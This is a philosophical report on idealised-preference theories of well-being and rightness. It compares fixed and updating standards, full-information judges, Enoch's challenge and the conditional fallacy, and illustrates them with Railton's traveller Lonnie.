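# Fixed and updating idealisation in ethics, and whether either can track what people really prefer

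## What it means to idealise preferences, and for the standard to be fixed or to update

In moral philosophy, to idealise is to take a person, a group or a world as it is, improve it in stated ways, and derive a standard from the result. The standard might concern what is good for someone, which acts are right, or which institutions are just. A philosopher idealises a person by holding that the person's good is whatever they would want if they knew all the facts, and idealises a world by counting an act right if it obeys the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. A fixed (static) standard is derived from one starting point and stays the same, while an updating (dynamic) standard changes when the people or judgments it is based on change. Both kinds face the same difficulty, because improving a person tends to change the wants that the standard was supposed to be based on.

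### Three senses of "real preferences"

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell by introspection, and milk would upset his stomach further. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would quickly make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. If Lonnie knew all this, he would want himself to drink the fluids.

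In an extension of Railton's story, Lonnie is on a long tour because he wants to see as many countries as he can, and he plans to catch the morning train to the next one. If he had a few months to think about how he wants to live, he would stop caring how many countries he sees and would rather be at home with his ageing parents. He already knows how his parents are and what the tour is like, so his aim would change because of the thinking, not because of new information about either.

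So the question of what Lonnie wants tonight has three answers. His *present preferences* are what he wants now, mistakes included. He wants the milk and the train. His *corrected preferences* are what he would want if he kept his present aims but made no errors of fact or reasoning. He would want clear fluids, and the train once he is well. His *reflective preferences* are what he would settle on after extended reflection, which may change his aims. He would then want clear fluids and a ticket home.

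People use "what he really wants" for any of the three, and theorists sometimes treat two of them as the same. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he falsely believes it works best. Ron's informed preference is for medication A. This only corrects his belief about the medication, since he wants to recover throughout.

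Harsanyi's next case, a drug addict, is harder to classify. After careful reflection, the addict decides that he would be better off without the drug, but he seldom has the willpower to refuse it. If he seems serious about quitting, Harsanyi calls the wish to quit his real preference, and also counts it as informed. But the addict may have known all along about the euphoria and about what the habit does to his health, his work and his family. In that case, reflection helps him decide between two things he already wants, and the result looks more like a reflective preference than a corrected one. Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands many times a day, or a fashionable taste that someone has talked himself into. These don't result from missing facts, so to exclude them someone has to judge which wants belong to the person in the first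 place.

Correction and reflection are not sharply distinct. Telling Lonnie about dehydration doesn't change his aims, but giving him complete and vivid knowledge of everything, including his parents' last years, might well change what he aims for.

### Why idealise at all

The usual reason for idealising preferences is that people's present preferences are often wrong by their own standards. People can want something that would do them no good, or fail to want something that would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

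These cases are a problem for subjectivists about well-being, who hold that things are good for a person because of that person's own desires. If subjectivists consider only present desires, they have to say that the doomed marriage is good for the woman, but if they ignore her desires altogether, they have given up subjectivism. Idealising seems to avoid both problems. What is good for the woman still depends on her own desires, but on the ones she would have if she knew how the marriage would go. Railton summarises a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

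A second motive for idealising is impartiality, which matters more when we ask what is right than when we ask what is good for Lonnie. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation in defence of idealisation, presents it as a way to step back from one's actual, imperfect point of view. The dissertation responds to four standard complaints, which are that idealising theories fail to guide action, that their ideal worlds are infeasible, that their recommendations alienate the people they are for, and that the choice of ideal is ad hoc. It argues that idealisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these faults. That may be right, but the last two complaints bear directly on accuracy, because a recommendation that alienates a person may no longer reflect that person, and an ad hoc choice of ideal gives no reason to trust the result.

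### Fixed standards, updating standards and feedback

To make the later theories easier to compare, this report uses P for the preferences or judgments a theory starts from, I for the procedure that idealises them, and S for the resulting standard. Subscripts mark time, so P₀ is P at the start and Pₜ is P at time t.

- Fixed standard: S = I(P₀), computed once.
- Updating standard: Sₜ = I(Pₜ), computed again as the data change.
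- Updating standard with a revisable procedure: Sₜ = Iₜ(Pₜ).
- Feedback: Pₜ₊₁ depends on both Pₜ and Sₜ.

Suppose a man writes down at thirty what a well-informed version of himself would want. If he still lives by what he wrote at sixty, he is using a fixed standard. If he redoes the exercise every birthday, he is using an updating one. He may also come to think that his detached way of doing the exercise misses what grief and love have taught him, and change the method. Then the idealisation procedure, I, has changed as well as his preferences, P. There is feedback if living by what he wrote shapes what he wants next. Without feedback, his wants may still change, through age or new friends, but the standard plays no part in changing them.

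A fixed formula can give different verdicts over time. On Railton's theory, something is good for Lonnie at time t if it serves an interest that rests on facts about Lonnie and his circumstances at t. Harsanyi's theory likewise uses only present preferences, actual or informed. In the notation, both theories are Sₜ = I(Pₜ) with I held constant. Neither man calls his theory dynamic, and most people who hold the views labelled "static" and "dynamic" here describe them in other words. Van der Burg's *Dynamic Ethics* (2003) uses "dynamic" in a different sense, for moralities that change with their societies, which can happen without anyone idealising anything. Views on sexuality and the treatment of animals have changed in this way over fifty years.

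The theories below differ mainly in what they substitute for I. Ideal observer theories use the reactions of an imagined judge who is informed and impartial. Ideal advisor theories use an informed version of the person whose good is in question, who considers what their uninformed self should want. Ideal-world theories derive rules from a world in which everyone accepts or follows them. On stepwise views, people start from their current standard and improve it one piece at a time. In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts their judgments and principles until the two agree.

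Several of these theories rely on the idea of a *fixed point*, a state that a procedure leaves unchanged. This requires S to be the same kind of thing as P, for instance a set of preferences. A toy case with invented numbers shows what a fixed point can and cannot establish. A number between 0 and 1 represents the weight a person gives to fitness against everything else, and the procedure always returns a standard halfway between that weight and 1. The person starts at 0.2, so the first standard is 0.6. If nothing else changes the person and there is no feedback, the weight stays at 0.2 and the standard at 0.6 however often anyone repeats the calculation.

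With feedback, the person moves half the distance to the standard in each period. If the standard is fixed at 0.6, the person's weights run 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and approach 0.6. If the standard updates, they run 0.2, 0.4, 0.55, 0.66 and approach 1, the procedure's only fixed point. In both cases the person comes to agree with the standard by moving towards it, so the eventual agreement is weak evidence that the standard captured what the person wanted at the beginning.

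### Tracking, constituting and two meanings of "accurate"

Whether a standard is accurate depends on what the procedure is for. A procedure *tracks* when it is meant to match a target that doesn't depend on the procedure. It *constitutes* when its result makes something true, so there is no independent target to match.

The philosopher David Enoch bases a well-known challenge on this difference, and Sobel sets it out in order to answer it. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and those improvements would have no point, or at least not that of making the watch more accurate. Subjectivists hold that suitably informed desires ground a person's good rather than just track it, so Enoch asks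 why they should bother to improve the desires.

Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what the options would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, keep hunger constant, vary the order and run the test double-blind so that nobody steers the taster towards a favoured answer. These precautions help the taster get an independent fact right, which is what each flavour is like to eat. The taster's liking can still settle which flavour is best for them. This seems to me a reason for correcting preferences, and a good answer to Enoch as far as it goes. It gives less support to reflective preferences. Lonnie already knew what touring and home were like, and greater accuracy about the options does not explain why his later aim should overrule his earlier one.

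Railton's own theory falls on the tracking side, though its prominent use of an idealised person makes this easy to miss. He turns an individual A into A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons flawlessly about means and ends. But A+'s wants do not make anything good for A. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear fluids good for him, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would choose as he does. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might assign a probability of one fifth to some event because the objective probability is one fifth, but the physicist's opinion does not make it so. On this view, Lonnie's good depends on facts about Lonnie and not on the idealising procedure.

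On a tracking theory, then, S is accurate in the ordinary sense if it matches the target, and even a carefully built ideal judge could in principle be wrong. On a constituting theory, I(P) cannot be wrong, because it is itself the target. People can still be wrong, in the ordinary sense, about what I(P) is. Lonnie, for example, may misjudge what he would want if he were informed. But if the procedure I is what makes answers right, nobody can defend one choice of I over another by how often it gives right answers, so the defence has to rest on something else, as Sobel's does.

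The difference also affects when a standard should update. If the target is independent of what anyone wants, a change in P is at most new evidence, and it calls for a new standard only if the new data are better than the old. If Lonnie's wants make things good for him, a change in his wants changes the target, so a standard based on last year's wants is out of date.

### Imagined and causal disturbance

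Idealising can distort its own data in two ways, the first of which happens only in imagination. The idealised A+ differs from the actual A, and some of the differences are side effects of the improvement. In Railton's example, A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has it all, though A still needs more. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want to want if he were in A's place, but concedes in a footnote that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own present desires aside. He calls this a measurement problem and thinks it calls for a "perturbation theory", meaning an account of how far the idealising itself has shifted the result. The idealising doesn't change the actual person, so Lonnie is still thirsty and still wants milk. The risk is that we wrongly infer what is good for him from what his imagined self wants.

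In the second kind of disturbance, the standard really changes people. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a long-planned European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners with friends to meet the daily goals on their Fitbits. Nguyen calls this "value capture", which happens when someone's surroundings offer a simplified version of a value, the person adopts it unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning. The example shows the causal pattern in the feedback formula, where what people want next depends partly on the standard in front of them, although a step count is not an idealised self and nobody derived it from the couple's considered wishes. Nguyen contrasts this with controlled use, in which a walker checks every few months whether counting steps has made her feel better, and stops counting if it has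 not.

Railton's footnote also mentions the causal kind. He observes that instruments for sampling preferences, and even mere reflection on one's preferences, tend to affect the preferences expressed. If someone actually works out his reflective preferences, instead of a philosopher only imagining that he does, the process may change what he wants.

Physicists use the term "observer effect" for a measurement that alters what it measures. The effect is an imperfect analogy for both kinds of disturbance. In the imagined case, nothing acts on anyone. In the causal case, the influence can last for years after the measurement, and people may welcome it. Nguyen points out that people buy Fitbits because they know the step counts will motivate them.

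## Fixed standards taken from a fully informed judge

Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Railton's traveller, is one of many imagined judges whose preferences philosophers have used as a standard. Sobel lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi, Rawls, Hare, Gauthier, Griffin and Kagan among those who developed or endorsed some version of the idea, and credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire it. Mill compared two things by asking which one people fully acquainted with both preferred, leaving moral considerations aside.

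### Building the judge

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the theory in stages, starting with the claim that something is good for a person if and only if the person desires it. Someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects is a counterexample. The theorist therefore revises the claim so that something is good for a person if and only if they would desire it after learning all about it and its consequences.

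A person who doesn't know the alternatives may choose badly, so perhaps they should know about those too, although Shemmer doubts that the theory needs this. They also need enough intelligence to understand the information. Even then, they may not know which of two films to see, because they can't know how each would affect them until they have watched both. They must also be instrumentally rational, which means choosing effective means to their ends. On the resulting theory, something is good for a person if and only if they would desire it given full information about every life open to them, the capacity to understand that information, experience of all those lives, and instrumental rationality.

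The construction starts with the actual person's desires and the dispositions that determine how those desires respond to new information. It then adds knowledge, intelligence, experience and skill in choosing means. The desires can change, since the purpose is to see which ones survive. But the theorist has to assume that the person's way of responding to facts stays the same, though the experience of a thousand lives might well change that too.

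Finally, the theorist takes the standard from the judge's ranking of the options, usually leaving out some preferences. For example, an informed mother may prefer to give her daughter a kidney, but it would be odd if that preference alone made the operation good for the mother. Sobel concedes that philosophers have found it hard to specify which preferences to exclude. In Railton's slightly different version, the theorist uses what the judge would want the uninformed person to want.

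### Firth, Brandt and Lewis

Roderick Firth's article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is about right and wrong, not about one person's good. On Firth's analysis, an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. The observer has these traits:

- omniscience about non-moral facts;
- omnipercipience, the ability to imagine all those facts vividly and at once;
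- disinterestedness, so that no particular person or thing gets special favour;
- dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions such as jealousy or love towards particular people;
- consistency, so that the same act always gets the same reaction;
- normality in every other respect.

Firth's standard takes nothing from the person whose act is being judged. Actual human psychology enters only through the last trait on his list, which is needed because knowledge, vividness and impartiality don't by themselves give anyone something to approve of. A normal human observer who vividly imagines a beating will recoil from it, but a differently built creature with the same information might not. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that theories of this type treat the observer's attitudes as what makes an act right, so in this report's terms the observer constitutes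 rightness rather than tracking rightness that was already there.

Richard Brandt used an ideal observer in his early work, but in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he turned to each person's own desires. He imagines a person calling the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the moments when they matter, while nobody praises or blames the person. A desire is rational if this process, which Brandt calls "cognitive psychotherapy", would leave it in place or produce it. Someone who avoids dogs because one bit her at the age of four might lose the aversion after dwelling on how few dogs bite. The facts include the science of the person's own day, logic and publicly available evidence, so Brandt requires much less than omniscience.

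Brandt's test is causal. A desire passes if it survives exposure to facts and logic, for whatever reason, so an aversion to dogs deep enough to withstand any amount of vivid information would count as rational. Accurate information can also do harm. In Allan Gibbard's example, a diner vividly pictures other people's innards and can no longer bear to eat in company.

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) begins with a schematic definition, on which values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. Lewis then has to explain what valuing is, what sorts of thing people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds by necessity. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account, the addict in Harry Frankfurt's well-known example, who desires a drug but wants not to desire it,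 doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal, for Lewis, when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. To find out whether solitude is a value, someone would imagine a solitary life as thoroughly as they could and see whether they wanted to want it.

These judges differ greatly in how much they must know. Firth's has to hold everything in mind at once, whereas Brandt's needs only the available facts that bear on the desire being examined. As Sobel points out, Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every true proposition. Bernard Williams, who uses a similar device to explain what reasons people have, requires only that the person has no false beliefs. Objections to omniscience are most serious for Firth and for Shemmer's full version of the theory.

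### What a fixed standard gets right

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) opens with three examples of people whose desires change. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses that desire after learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen after finding out that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the later desire seems to be an improvement, and the new information seems to be the reason.

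A standard taken from an informed judge explains what was wrong with the earlier desire. The thirsty man sincerely wants the drink, so a theory that considers only present preferences can't explain why he is mistaken. A theory with a list of objectively good things can, but the list needs a defence. With an informed judge, his mistake is the gap between what he wants and what he would want if he knew what was in the glass. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, adds that people already deliberate this way when they ask what they would think if they understood a situation better, or if some emotion or bias weren't blinding them. He also describes Harriet, who sadistically wants a co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. By considering the attitudes she would have after idealisation, a subjectivist can say that her present desire is, or at least could be, mistaken.

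The other attraction is stability. Suppose an employee drafts a resignation letter on Monday, after an insulting meeting, and tears it up on Tuesday. Her preferences differ between the two days only because her mood does. If idealising her preferences removes the effects of mood, the result is the same on both days, and she can judge the letter by a standard that her anger didn't produce.

Information by itself doesn't remove moods. An angry person can know all the facts, and a depressed person may remember exactly what dinner with friends is like and still not want to go. Firth gets stability by making the observer dispassionate. A theorist of personal good has to add a similar condition and justify it. Sobel's ice-cream test keeps hunger constant between tastings because hunger distorts the taster's impression of the flavours. One could argue that depression similarly distorts people's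 expectations of what they will enjoy. But this justification doesn't apply when a mood leaves those expectations accurate and just makes everything matter less to the person.

### Describing ideal conditions without assuming the answer

A theorist could make any judge infallible by definition. Suppose someone proposes that a life is good for a person if and only if the person would prefer it under whatever conditions make such preferences correct. This is true but uninformative, like the claim that the number of stars is even if and only if a person in a position to get it right would judge it even. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls such descriptions of the conditions "whatever it takes" specifications and asks for substantial ones instead.

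Philip Pettit discusses the same requirement for concepts that depend on how people respond to things. Suppose that something is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. "Normal" can't just mean whatever makes red things look red. Pettit solves this by looking at how people deal with disagreement. When a jacket looks red to one person and brown to another, or red in the street and brown indoors, people assume that something has interfered with one of the responses, and they look for a cause, such as tinted glasses, a sodium lamp or an eye disease. Observers and conditions are normal when they are free of the interfering factors that this practice would expose. This gives "normal" a meaning without anyone having to know in advance which things are red.

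It is less clear that this practice works as well for values. People who disagree about the colour of a jacket can usually trace the disagreement to the lighting, but a disagreement about whether solitude is worth wanting may persist after both people have ruled out every mistake and bias they know of. One of them may still be subject to an undiscovered distortion, or the disagreement may simply reflect differences between them as people. If the list of known distortions grows, the idealising procedure changes too, and the standard is no longer entirely fixed.

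Firth's ideal observer is omniscient only about non-moral facts, which keeps the definition from being empty. An observer who knew every moral fact would approve of the right acts, but that approval would not explain what makes them right. Firth's requirement that the observer be "normal" is weaker, because a theorist could use the word to mean "morally sound" without saying so. Brandt's requirement of facts and logic and Lewis's requirement of imaginative acquaintance clearly avoid bringing in moral assumptions.

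A judge could have all the facts, sound logic and a vivid imagination without being kind. The obvious repair is to add that the judge is benevolent. Shemmer objects that being benevolent towards someone means intending to promote their well-being, so using a benevolent judge to define well-being is circular. Kawall similarly accepts that a theory based on an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient needs an independent account of the virtues. Such an account is feasible for a theory of right action, since someone might explain honesty and courage without first defining "right", but it is harder to give for a theory of well-being.

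### Enoch's challenge

Even a well-specified judge needs a justification. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that improving a procedure makes sense when there is an independent truth for it to track, as a watch tracks the time, and that subjectivists deny there is any such truth about a person's good. He thinks relying on actual desires gives subjectivists a natural motivation for their view but plainly wrong verdicts, while relying on idealised desires gives them better verdicts but no explanation of why those desires should count.

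Enoch considers several defences of idealised theories. One is that they give the right verdicts. He replies that philosophers could in principle construct many theories that agree on every case, so agreement with the cases isn't enough to recommend one. Another defence, from Lewis, is that the theories fit ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether they would like something try to imagine it better, and then trust their reaction more. Enoch accepts this description but thinks it supports his side. In his view, ordinary people are realists about value, and they imagine things carefully because they hope to find out something that is true however they react.

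The last response to Enoch's argument is to admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and to offer an improved replacement. Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against this response. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all presented their theories in this way, so the concession exempts much of what Enoch set out to attack.

Sobel's own answer is that idealising gives a person a more accurate idea of what the options are like, and he develops this into a claim about the objects of desire. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart desires the marriage as she falsely imagines it. In one sense she does want to marry him, but her desire doesn't respond to what the marriage would really be like, so in another sense it isn't a desire for that marriage. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they learn more about something and say they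 never "really" wanted it. If desires make things good, it seems reasonable to start with desires for the things themselves. He finds the same thought in Sidgwick, who asked what someone would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

He also doubts Enoch's suspicion that theorists idealise to get answers they have already decided on. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed judge would want, so a theorist who wanted to rig the results would have chosen a more predictable judge.

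Enoch also argues that actual desires should be the subjectivist's default because only they connect a person's good to the person as they are. Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated from things they would like if they knew about them. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might not be their own. People do feel alienated from some of their actual desires, as Harriet does from her sadistic one.

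This defence of idealising is good but limited. It justifies adding information only as far as that improves the forecast of the options. It gives no reason to want a judge with vast intelligence or an encyclopaedic memory unless the forecast requires them. It also doesn't obviously help with Gibbard's diner, whose picture of the other guests is accurate but whose new revulsion still seems to be no guide to his good. Sobel accepts this limit, writing that an idealisation loses this rationale if it can't provide the accurate forecast.

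Murphy (1999) proposes dropping the idealised information and returning to a simple theory on which a person's good depends on what they actually desire. He thinks the reasons philosophers give for idealising are inadequate. Sobel discusses a related proposal by Donald Hubin that shows how such a theory might handle mistakes. Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. The thirsty man wants relief for its own sake and wants the glass only as a means to it. Since the poison wouldn't give him relief, drinking it isn't good for him, and we don't need an imagined judge to explain why. If someone gets what they were after and is disappointed, that is a sign that they never desired it intrinsically.

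Sobel grants that this simple theory may match ordinary verdicts as well as idealised theories do. Enoch is less impressed, because someone who counts only intrinsic desires must also explain why. The main difficulty is with things people have never encountered. The man who has never tasted pineapple may already want pleasant tastes for their own sake, in which case the simple theory can explain why pineapple would be good for him. If he had no existing desire that pineapple would satisfy, the theory would imply that it was not good for him, however much he would love it.

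### Whether one judge could hold all the information

Fifteen years before his reply to Enoch, Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. The judge can't learn what every life open to a person would be like from descriptions alone, because some things can only be learned through experience. So the judge has to live those lives, and Sobel considers two ways to arrange this.

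In the serial version, the judge lives one life after another and remembers them all. Sobel illustrates the problem with the first kiss. A judge who remembers kisses from earlier lives can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anyone would. The same holds for other experiences that depend on inexperience, such as having a first child or spending a first year away from home. The judge therefore learns what the later lives are like for someone who remembers earlier ones, which the actual person wouldn't. The result may also depend on the order of the lives.

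The other version wipes the judge's memory between lives. Each first kiss is then a first kiss, but nobody can compare them. If all the memories come back at the end, the judge again remembers many first kisses and sees each in light of the others. If they don't come back, the theorist has separate verdicts from judges who have each lived one life, and these may conflict. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, lists the suggestion that some procedure could weigh and combine the verdicts, but nobody has specified the procedure.

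Suppose a judge who has just lived as a hermit scores the hermit's life 8 and a life in the city 5, while a judge who has just lived in the city scores them 4 and 9. The city wins on average, by 7 to 6, but a vote between the judges is a tie. It is also unclear whether one judge's 8 means the same as the other's. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) cites Gibbard for the view, which he finds in Sidgwick, that the problem of comparing different people's utilities arises just as much within one person. Whoever chooses the rule for combining scores therefore helps to decide what is good for the person, and the person's own desires don't supply that rule.

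Rosati argues against the ideal of a "bird's-eye" view that takes in all the points of view a person would have in all their possible lives. Points of view can exclude one another. A believer at prayer feels that someone is listening, while an atheist watching the same prayer feels that nobody is. The judge would have to feel both things to know what the prayer is like from both sides, and feel them at the same time to compare them. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against the view as usually stated.

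Several replies try to make the judge's task easier. Gerald Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one judge appreciate different viewpoints, and Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time, using a points system for ties. Campbell accepts that the ranking, like people's rankings of ice creams, would be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that the judge must occupy a life's point of view to assess it, since knowing facts about the life could be enough. If Tupa is right, the problem of the first kiss disappears, but so does much of Sobel's later reason for idealising, which relies on the judge knowing what the options feel like.

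A more modest response is to accept that the judge can't rank everything. One commenter on Gwern's outline proposes that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose life A and others life B, the two lives are incomparable for that person. Another comment contrasts Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. We can see that Alice's day is better without having lived every possible life. This seems right, and Sobel's argument doesn't apply to such easy cases. It shows that the theory can't rank all lives. That limit would be most damaging in choices between very different careers, countries or faiths, where an informed judge would be most useful.

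Gwern rejects a more basic assumption, that the judge must never make a mistake. He argues that every moral system gets some cases wrong, so an objection that demands perfection would count against all of them. Whether a full-information theorist can use this reply depends on the judge's role. A judge who tracks an independent good can get it slightly wrong and still be useful. If the judge's preferences determine what is good, they can't be wrong about the good, but the judge can still be wrong about what a life would be like. A theorist could settle for a judge who makes fewer such errors, but would then have to explain which errors matter and which of the many imperfect judges to listen to.

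Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but relies more on empirical considerations. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and the judge's view of what is good would keep changing as more information came in. Restricting the judge to what the science of the day has established, as Brandt does, would make this manageable. Loeb objects that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the state of science. Rest would be good for a patient in 1800 and antibiotics for a patient today, even if they had the same illness and tastes, simply because of what their contemporaries had found out. Defenders reply that an ideal judge wouldn't have these human limits, but Loeb answers that such a judge would violate the laws of psychology. Gwern, a materialist, isn't persuaded, since physics may allow minds quite unlike ours. That is a fair point about what is possible, but such a mind is less obviously a version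 of the person it is judging.

Even if a coherent judge exists, people would still have to find out its verdict, and the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubts that they could even begin to anticipate it. But Kawall argues that we can predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. He adds that we don't need certainty, only reliable methods. He suggests learning from admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933 and knew the lives of poor people well. If she treated suffering as important and ignored the motion of distant comets, a virtuous ideal observer would probably do the same.

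This works for questions on which good people tend to react as the observer would. It helps less with what is good for a particular person, because nobody can learn from Day's example whether they would enjoy a solitary life.

### Whether the informed self has authority

Even a clear and knowable verdict from the judge might have no claim on the person. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains that Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Rosati concludes that if a person learns that her fully informed self would want something for her, this should have some pull on her. But the judge acquires its information through experiences that could alter its character a great deal, so the actual person may reasonably reply that the judge is "not really her".

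Shemmer illustrates the worry with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. That self wants to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's afternoon good. Murphy compares the doubt to an objection to Rawls, who bases principles of justice on what imaginary people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Critics ask why that choice should bind real people.

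Rosati allows that the informed self's reactions could have authority even if it weren't the same person in the ordinary sense, provided its point of view answered the concerns that made someone seek fuller information in the first place. Her deeper worry is that so much experience might give the judge traits that the actual person would find repugnant. Sobel adds that the limits idealisation removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone may care about her choice of career partly because she has one life and can't try them all, and a judge who had tried them all might find it hard to care which one she picked.

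Defenders have responded to different parts of this argument. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati's complaint that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. A timid man may have an ideal of courage that conflicts with most of what he wants. Beaulieu replies that this ideal is also one of his motives, so the idealisation includes it. Sarch (2010) disputes the argument's starting point, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments shows that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for them.

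Sarch's conclusion would remove the authority objection, but many full-information theorists can't comfortably accept it. They idealise a person's own desires because they want the standard to belong to that person. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the thought that the standard for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. A theorist who gives up the standard's connection to what the person can care about also gives up a main reason for preferring desires to a list of objective goods.

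Rosati's own proposal keeps the connection differently, by giving the person a say in how the idealising works. As Sobel reports it, she considers what people would want under conditions that they themselves accept as authoritative when they are sober and aware. But someone who comes to distrust detached reflection and trust her friends' advice would change the procedure, so this standard is fixed only while her view of good judgment stays the same.

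### Zhuang's trilemma

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton can't have both things he wants from an informed judge. Railton wants a person's good to consist of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it, and he also wants it to give the person a reason to act. Zhuang's example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and is about to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is good for David in itself, and asks how anyone could tell that the idealised David would want him to go to the festival.

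Perhaps nobody can tell without already knowing that music is good for David. Zhuang thinks the theory then risks being circular, because what is good for David ultimately depends on what he thinks is good for him. Or perhaps we can tell because David is already a music fan. His good then depends on his present state of mind, and the theory overlooks people who have never heard music but would love it. The last possibility is that full information would turn David into a fan. But if he feels nothing for music now, Zhuang sees no reason for him to stand in a crowd listening to it.

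Zhuang thinks Lonnie's case seems easier only because we share Lonnie's interest in health and can guess what he would want. Zhuang also considers the reply that music is just a means to pleasure, which everybody wants, but rejects it because people value things such as friendship and liberty for their own sakes.

Railton seems able to answer two parts of the trilemma. First, even if we don't know what the idealised David would want, there may still be a fact about it, and Railton's theory concerns that fact. Zhuang anticipates this reply and insists that the fact would rest on unexplained personal desires, but Railton could explain those desires by David's constitution, as he does with Lonnie. Second, Railton can accept that David's good depends on his musical taste. He needs a person's good to be independent of opinions about it, and David can be mistaken about his own taste.

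The case in which information turns David into a fan is more serious, but it covers two situations. In the first, David is indifferent to music only because he has heard so little of it, and he would enjoy himself within ten minutes of arriving. He is then like the man who has never tasted pineapple, and the idealised David's wish is a good guide to what he would like as he is. In the second, he would come to love music only after years of experience that left him a different man. The idealised David then has a taste that the actual David doesn't have and wouldn't acquire by going tonight, so Rosati's question about the judge's authority applies again.

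## How imagining an ideal person can remove the preferences to be reported

Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, would benefit from asking a pharmacist why he feels so ill. His fully informed self, Lonnie-Plus, has no wish to ask because he already knows. If we work out what is good for Lonnie from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, we will wrongly conclude that Lonnie needn't ask either. Lonnie-Plus may have exactly the same aims as Lonnie, and lacks the wish to ask only because learning the facts removed his need to. This differs from the case of an idealised David, who might acquire a taste that the actual David lacks after years of concerts.

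The mistaken conclusion comes from a simple analysis of what is good for a person:

*x is good for A if and only if A would want x under conditions C.*

C might be full information, flawless reasoning or a calm temper. The analysis works when putting A in C doesn't change what is good for A and only helps A see it more clearly. But sometimes being in C would change whether x is good for A. The improved A's wants are then no guide to what is good for the actual A, and a philosopher who relies on them commits the *conditional fallacy*. Robert Shope named the mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). He found it in the work of several leading theorists of knowledge and in ethics, including Rawls's definition of "good" and some ideal observer theories.

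### How the simple analysis fails

The fallacy also arises outside theories of value. In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen illustrates it with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. On one analysis, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in good light. The chameleon is green while it sits unseen on a leaf, but it blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. It would therefore look red to any observer, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is red even while unseen.

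Southwood's *Contractualism for Us as We Are* uses as an example a traditional analysis of ability, on which a person is able to do something if and only if she would succeed if she chose to. Susan Wolf describes a woman, attacked on a dark street, who is too terrified even to consider screaming. The analysis implies that she is able to scream, because she would scream if she chose to. But she could choose to scream only if she were already less terrified than she is.

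Lonnie's case works the same way, since full information would remove the ignorance that makes asking the pharmacist good for him. Describing full information more carefully won't help, because any version that includes the fact about dehydration would also remove that ignorance.

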